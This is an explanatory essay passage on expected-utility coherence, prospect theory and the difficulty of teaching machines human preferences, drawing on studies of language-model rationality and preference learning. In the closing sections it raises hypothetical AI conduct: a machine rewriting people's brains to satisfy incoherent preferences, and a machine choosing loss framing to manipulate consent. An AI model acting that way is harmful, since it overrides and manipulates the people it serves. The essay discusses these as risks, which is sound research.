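The people in the experiments were not obviously resolute, but the framing effect may have protected them instead. The switch game has the same two-stage structure as Kahneman and Tversky's Problem 10, where most people, choosing in advance, ignored the first stage and took the sure prize. People who treated the switch game this way would want setting A throughout and pay nothing. To collect the first penny, the seller would need to describe the options as overall chances of 34% and 33%, so the framing effect protects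 people only if the seller describes the game in stages.

### Preferences with gaps

Expected utility also requires completeness, but the argument that agents who violate it can be exploited is weaker. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, pointed out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are, but they need further assumptions about how agents choose over time.

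Thornley's example of incompleteness is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when the egg comes with an extra dollar. This is a gap in their preferences rather than indifference, since someone who was indifferent would choose the egg with the extra dollar. A person with this gap might trade the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, and end up a dollar poorer.

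They can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Once they have given up the egg, they keep the album rather than accept the egg minus a dollar. Thornley argues that, if an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming, this policy blocks every money pump for completeness and never makes the agent act against a preference.

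Gustafsson discusses a similar approach, on which agents follow a plan as long as they don't prefer to abandon it. He replies that abandoning the plan would not be irrational either. He may be right, but Thornley's point is more relevant to predicting what AI will do. An agent that can avoid a loss without giving anything up has a good reason to do so.

However, Thornley's policy doesn't protect someone with the Allais pattern. At 12:05 they strictly prefer the certain $24,000 to the gamble, and the policy lets them take it because $24,000 is not worse than the locked switch they turned down. Thornley also notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. This is true of the argument for the full independence axiom, but the money pump against a simple preference reversal like the one in the switch game works without that assumption. To avoid such pumps, an agent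 with human-like violations of independence must act against its current preference, which an agent whose preferences are only incomplete need not do.

### How strong is the pressure?

Katja Grace, writing for the research group AI Impacts, defends a weaker claim than Omohundro's. She holds that coherence arguments identify an incentive to be coherent, but that an AI may not become coherent as a result. An AI's owners have this incentive too. For example, if someone refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and their AI then buys them one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together could have done better, so the owner has a reason to fix the AI.

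Grace argues that the pressure toward coherence can be weak, because humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years and are "insistently incoherent" about Allais's gambles. But she warns against applying this timescale to machines, because computers have quickly acquired abilities that humans took far longer to develop. The strength of the pressure also depends on how easily an agent can notice and correct conflicts among its preferences.

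In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh used humans more directly as evidence against Omohundro. They accepted that an AI *could* come to maximise expected utility but questioned whether it very likely *would*. They argued that if AI systems can have any motivation that humans can, humans should feel the same drive to become more rational, but many do not, and some even avoid becoming more rational.

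They also gave reasons why an agent might decline to change. Calculating expected utilities exactly takes too much computation in the real world. An agent that converted its goals into a utility function might leave out something it valued and lose it permanently. And people who are exploitable in theory lose little in practice. They buy extended warranties, but they rarely lose money repeatedly to the same obvious trick. An agent that is not yet an expected utility maximiser need not find small avoidable losses intolerable, as a maximiser would.

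This last point exposes a gap in Omohundro's argument, which works only if the agent cares enough about possible losses to redesign itself. The human evidence is weaker on self-modification, because people can't edit their decision-making directly. But Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could correct their choices with little effort and still left many of the conflicts in place, so being able to remove an inconsistency is evidently not enough to make an agent do it.

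### Are more capable language models more coherent?

Tests of language models suggest that coherence rises with capability, though unevenly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They fitted a utility to each outcome. Stronger models had more consistent preferences, and the chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a preference cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes.

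These results concern preferences averaged over different presentations. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent instead of inconsistent. In open-ended questions, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so the utilities do not explain many of their choices.

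*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested the effects of order and framing by giving 20 models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles. It compared their answers with those of an agent that always maximises the average payout. The choices of leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, correlated with that agent's at 0.86 to 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for leading conversational models. For people it was 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people depart from expected utility. The order of the options and gain or loss wording barely affected reasoning models, but affected conversational models more than they affected people.

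An agent can be coherent without maximising the average payout, so a low correlation could reflect consistent caution. Sensitivity to wording is better evidence of incoherence. Ge and colleagues compared related versions of open models and found that training in mathematical reasoning seemed to explain most of the difference between the two groups.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and also found that models satisfied them more often when they reasoned before answering. They then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. It weighted outcomes nearly in proportion to their probabilities and showed little loss aversion, but it strongly favored a known 50% chance of winning over a bet with unknown odds. When a prompt told it to feel fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the payout. That may reflect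 obedience more than incoherence, since the prompt could be read as a request for a fearful answer.

Models can be consistent in some ways even without reasoning. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments by producing a single token, the smallest unit of text a model writes. The models almost never chose in cycles or picked an investment with a lower return and higher risk. But changing an option's place in the list, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, changed how strongly they preferred one investment to another. This changed which one they chose only when two options were nearly equally appealing.

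Attempts to fit prospect theory to models' choices have given mixed results:

| Study | Models | Estimates of loss aversion (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* | 7 | 0.01 to 4.00 |
| *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) | 9 | 0.88 to 1.59 |

For comparison, the median loss-aversion coefficient in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study was 2.25, where 1 means that losses and gains count equally. Wang and colleagues judged two of their seven fits unreliable and told the two reasoning models not to calculate expected values, which may have made those models less consistent than usual. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, prospect theory fitted best for eight of the nine models, yet their choices largely followed expected value. Prospect theory reduces to expected value when every parameter equals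 1, so a good fit does not by itself show that a model is human-like.

Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, tested five models in a range of scenarios and reached a different conclusion. Payne found framing effects like those in people and suggested that models absorb them from human language. The effects varied with the wording of the scenario, which fits the sensitivity of conversational models in Ge's study and means that results from bare lotteries may not carry over to choices with more context.

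The trend across these studies weakens the case for using human incoherence to predict how advanced AI agents will behave, because the models that reason best tend to choose less like the people in the 1979 experiments. But the trend does not confirm Omohundro's explanation. None of these models became more coherent by finding and removing weaknesses in its own design. Training made them more coherent, and developers can direct that training. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to adopt whatever level of risk aversion they chose, and its choices closely matched the target.

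## Why prospect theory is a difficulty for machines that learn human preferences

It is hard to write down exactly what a machine should pursue, so engineers often have it learn this from people. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program uses a person's actions to infer a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number for how good it is. Chatbot developers do something similar when they ask people which of two replies is better and fit a reward function to the answers. Both methods rely on an assumption about how choices relate to preferences, and the people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments don't fit the usual one.

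### What a program infers from a refused bet

The usual assumption is the *noisy-rational model*, or Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often but make random errors. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

where EU(c) is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best option. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that researchers have extended the formula from actions to stated comparisons and even to language. But they object that it leaves out systematic errors. In this model the worse option is never the more likely choice.

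Consider someone who values money in proportion to its amount, except that losses count 2.25 times, the 1992 estimate of λ. An even chance of winning 150 or losing 100 scores .5 × 150 − .5 × 2.25 × 100 = −37.5, so they usually refuse it, even though it gains 25 on average. A program that assumes utility is proportional to money can't explain this. Its best fit is β = 0, which treats the person's choices as coin tosses. A program that can also fit a curved utility function will explain the refusals with one that flattens sharply as wealth grows.

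The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that the resulting curve is absurd. If the person would refuse this bet at every level of wealth, the next 150 must always add less utility than the last 100 did. Because utility flattens with wealth, one more unit of money at the top of that 250-unit range is worth less than two thirds of what it is worth at the bottom. This holds at every level of wealth, so each extra 250 cuts the value of a further unit by more than a third.

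If a unit at the person's present wealth is worth 1, no prize can be worth more than 250 × (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …) = 750. The value of a unit rises by at least half with every 250 lost, so losing 600 costs at least 250 + 375 + 225 = 850. Someone with this utility function would therefore refuse an even chance of losing 600 or winning any sum, however large. The loss-averse person would accept once the prize exceeded 1,350. An automated adviser that had fitted the curve would still refuse an even chance of losing 600 or winning a million on this person's behalf.

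Rabin's own examples use even milder refusals. An expected utility maximiser who always turns down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 must turn down an even chance of losing $100, however large the possible gain. A similar result holds even if the refusals stop at some level of wealth. Someone who rejects an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 whenever they have less than $300,000 must, at $290,000, reject an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million. Some economists reply that no sensible expected utility maximiser would refuse the small bet over so wide a range. That may defend the theory, but a program that learns preferences from people who keep refusing such bets still has to fit some model to their choices.

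Defining utility on gains and losses avoids the absurd curve, but the program then needs the reference point, which can depend on wording. In Problems 11 and 12, for example, the final amounts were identical, so a noisy-rational model based on final wealth must predict the same split of answers to both. Across the two problems combined, 58% of people took the sure option. A model fitted to the pooled answers would therefore imply that people were close to indifferent, though clear majorities in the two groups chose opposite options.

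### Behaviour does not separate goals from errors

A machine can't tell from behaviour alone which model of a person is better. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, the procedure that turns wants into actions, biases included. From the person's behaviour π, the machine can learn only that p(R) = π. Every possible R satisfies this equation with some planner, because one planner ignores R and always outputs π. More observation doesn't help, because the result holds even if the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation.

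Scientists often resolve this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They found that three useless explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces their behaviour anyway.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and succeeds perfectly.
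- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and fails every time.

A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it also has to record how strong each bias is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. They did prove that favouring simpler explanations can't rule out the opposite goal, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length. The proof requires a programming language that can express such reversals briefly, as ordinary languages can.

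The refused bet has at least three explanations of this kind, and they recommend different things:

| What the person wants | How they decide | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid losses, which matter 2.25 times as much as gains | They pick the best option | Refuse the bet |
| Money, in proportion to its amount | They mistakenly give losses 2.25 times their proper weight | Accept the bet |
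| The reverse of the first row | They pick the worst option by their own standards | Accept the bet and look for more losses |

Nobody would believe the third explanation, but the choice between the other two has practical consequences. A machine that accepted 100 such bets would gain 2,500 on average, with about a 2% chance of ending up behind. But if each loss really hurts the person that much, the machine would also have put them through about 50 painful losses they had tried to avoid.

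Experiments do not settle whether the patterns prospect theory describes are preferences or mistakes, and asking people might not either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. A program that learns preferences therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

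Economists face the same problem when they design policies to help people pursue their own goals. One approach is to treat cumulative prospect theory as a description of people's biases and remove those biases to recover the underlying preferences. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, argues that this is problematic even if expected utility is the right standard and prospect theory describes choices accurately. It is also unclear which parts of the theory count as biases. Loss aversion and probability weighting are the obvious candidates, but Kahneman and Tversky traced the curvature of the value function to perception too. Removing all three would leave everyone maximising their average payout, which few people would recognise as their true preference.

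### What happens when programs model the bias

Researchers have tried making the normative assumptions explicit by building a particular bias into the program. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards that makes people abandon their plans. They gave their program the routes of a simulated person walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. In one test, the person ate at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, taking a detour around a doughnut shop on the way to the café.

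A standard model infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. The program that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed. Both figures are only slightly above half, so the trips left the preference in doubt. The agreement shows only that the program's assumptions about temptation match people's, because the test had no independent record of what the person wanted.

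*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a program could learn the bias instead of having engineers specify it. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the planner. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence and hyperbolic discounting moving around 14-by-14 grids. Each method inferred a reward function, and the researchers measured how much true reward a machine would earn by pursuing it.

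| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume that the person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the bias, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn the bias from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the bias with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without a starting assumption that people are roughly good at getting what they want, the network learned almost nothing useful about their goals, yet it predicted their actions better than the other methods did. It predicted 72.4% of the optimal simulated person's moves on new grids, compared with 63.6% for the same method with the starting assumption. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a program has learned what someone wants.

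When the simulated person acted optimally, the learned planners also did worse than an exact planning model, recovering rewards worth only about 87% of the maximum compared with 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that programs would need a middle ground between learning biases from data and using what researchers already know about them.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much less accurately a program infers people's rewards when it assumes the wrong bias. They used simulated people because real people's true rewards are unknown, and estimating them would require assuming which biases affected their answers. In small random environments, treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than keeping the program's initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because they haven't looked far enough ahead to see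 a larger one. A noisy-rational model infers that the two rewards are worth about the same to them.

With the right model, however, a biased person could reveal more about their preferences than a rational one. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars almost regardless of how much they wanted to go fast. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. An observer could therefore learn much more about the second driver's desire for speed.

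This advantage did not extend to loss aversion. Chan and colleagues tested several biases in random environments, and only "Prospect Bias" never made behaviour more informative than a rational person's, at any strength. Their version shrank large rewards and multiplied losses by a constant. It left out probability weighting and fixed the reference point at zero, so the study did not test the parts of prospect theory that make choices depend on wording. Neither Evans's team nor Shah's modelled loss aversion. These studies support modelling biases in general, but they give little evidence of how well a machine could correct for prospect theory in real people.

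### Prospect theory in language-model training

Developers have used prospect theory more directly to train language models. *KTO* (Ethayarajh et al., 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down for each reply. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, needs pairs of replies in which someone has marked the better one.

For each reply, KTO calculates r, the logarithm of how many times more likely the model in training is to produce it than the original model was. The average of r over the model's own replies, z₀, serves as the reference point. The value of a reply is then

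v = λ₁σ(β(r − z₀)) if the person liked it, and v = λ₂σ(β(z₀ − r)) if they did not.

Training raises v, which makes liked replies more likely and disliked ones less likely. The function σ is S-shaped, like the 1979 value function. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose σ because the original power function was harder to optimise. In models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed methods that train on pairs of replies, and it could match DPO with up to 90% fewer liked replies.

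This success does not mean that KTO has learned how people feel about risk. A "gain" in the formula is a change in the probability of a reply, not something that happens to the person who rated it. By default λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, so the method gives losses no extra weight. The original formula also has no probability weighting. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added a form of it, based on distorted perceptions of probability, to KTO, DPO and another training method. They found that training on stored replies could then work as well as training on fresh ones. Both papers use prospect theory to get better results from feedback, but leave open whether a machine should respect or correct the biases in that feedback.

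### What should the machine aim at?

Some researchers want machines to pursue what people would want after reflection. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommend this partly because they see a risk in having a very powerful machine try to satisfy people's current desires. No outcome can fully satisfy incoherent preferences, so a machine that maximised satisfaction might rewrite the preferences. It could, for example, alter people's brains so that they wanted only to lie quietly on the ground.

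The danger depends on how engineers specify the goal. A machine that judged every outcome by the preferences people had at the start would gain nothing from changing them later. But if those preferences conflict, they don't give the machine a single standard. The machine could also exploit the conflict without altering anyone's brain. In a choice like the one in Problems 11 and 12, it could win approval for the gamble by describing the options as losses.

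Muehlhauser and Helm instead propose *value extrapolation*, working out what a person would want if they knew more and had resolved the conflicts among their desires. Reflection might remove contradictions and bring different people's values closer together. They also suggest that people may already have a hidden utility function in the part of the brain that plans towards goals, but that habits and other simpler systems prevent them from following it consistently. However, participants in the 1979 experiments gave considered answers to written questions, so habit does not obviously explain their choices.

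They acknowledge that nobody knows which method of extrapolation to use or whether it would lead to a unique set of values. The Allais choices suggest that the result might not be unique, since correcting either answer removes the conflict but leads to a different utility function. The machine would need another reason to choose between the corrections, and if it guided the person's reflection, it could influence which one they made.

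Commenters on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* disagreed about whether a better theory of human error could help. One said that expected utility has arguments in its favour as a standard for what people could value on reflection, whereas prospect theory has none. This commenter thought that approximating inconsistent preferences with a utility function might be a reasonable compromise, since no machine can fully satisfy them. The commenter also doubted that anyone would find a "super-prospect theory" that captured all of people's inconsistencies, and thought it better to assume very little about people, not even that they would answer the same question the same way twice.

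Another commenter replied that such a theory was necessary. If a machine's model of people allows for any kind of inconsistency, the machine can't identify any change as an improvement, because every change will conflict with some preference. It needs a way to determine which preferences to respect. This commenter loved their children far more than chocolate, but sometimes didn't want the children around and almost always wanted chocolate. A machine that gave priority to the most consistent preference would rank chocolate above the children.

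The example is a good objection to treating consistency as a measure of importance. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits what a super-prospect theory could do. However well it predicted behaviour, we could not use it to tell which departures from expected utility were errors without also judging what people ought to care about. A theory that included that judgement would be partly ethical, and the disagreement over loss aversion would reappear in it.

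Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that those preferences change with time and context, so they are a poor basis for a general-purpose assistant. They propose that a machine should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

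For a financial adviser, such standards might include explaining a bet in terms of both gains and final wealth, and not choosing wording to win consent. A machine could follow these rules without knowing whether its client's loss aversion was a value or a mistake. But if the client asked it to invest for them, it would still have to decide how much weight to give their losses. Role-based standards can narrow that decision, for example by requiring the machine to ask first or to avoid losses the client could not afford. However, the people who write the standards would have to settle some of the same questions about what counts as an error.
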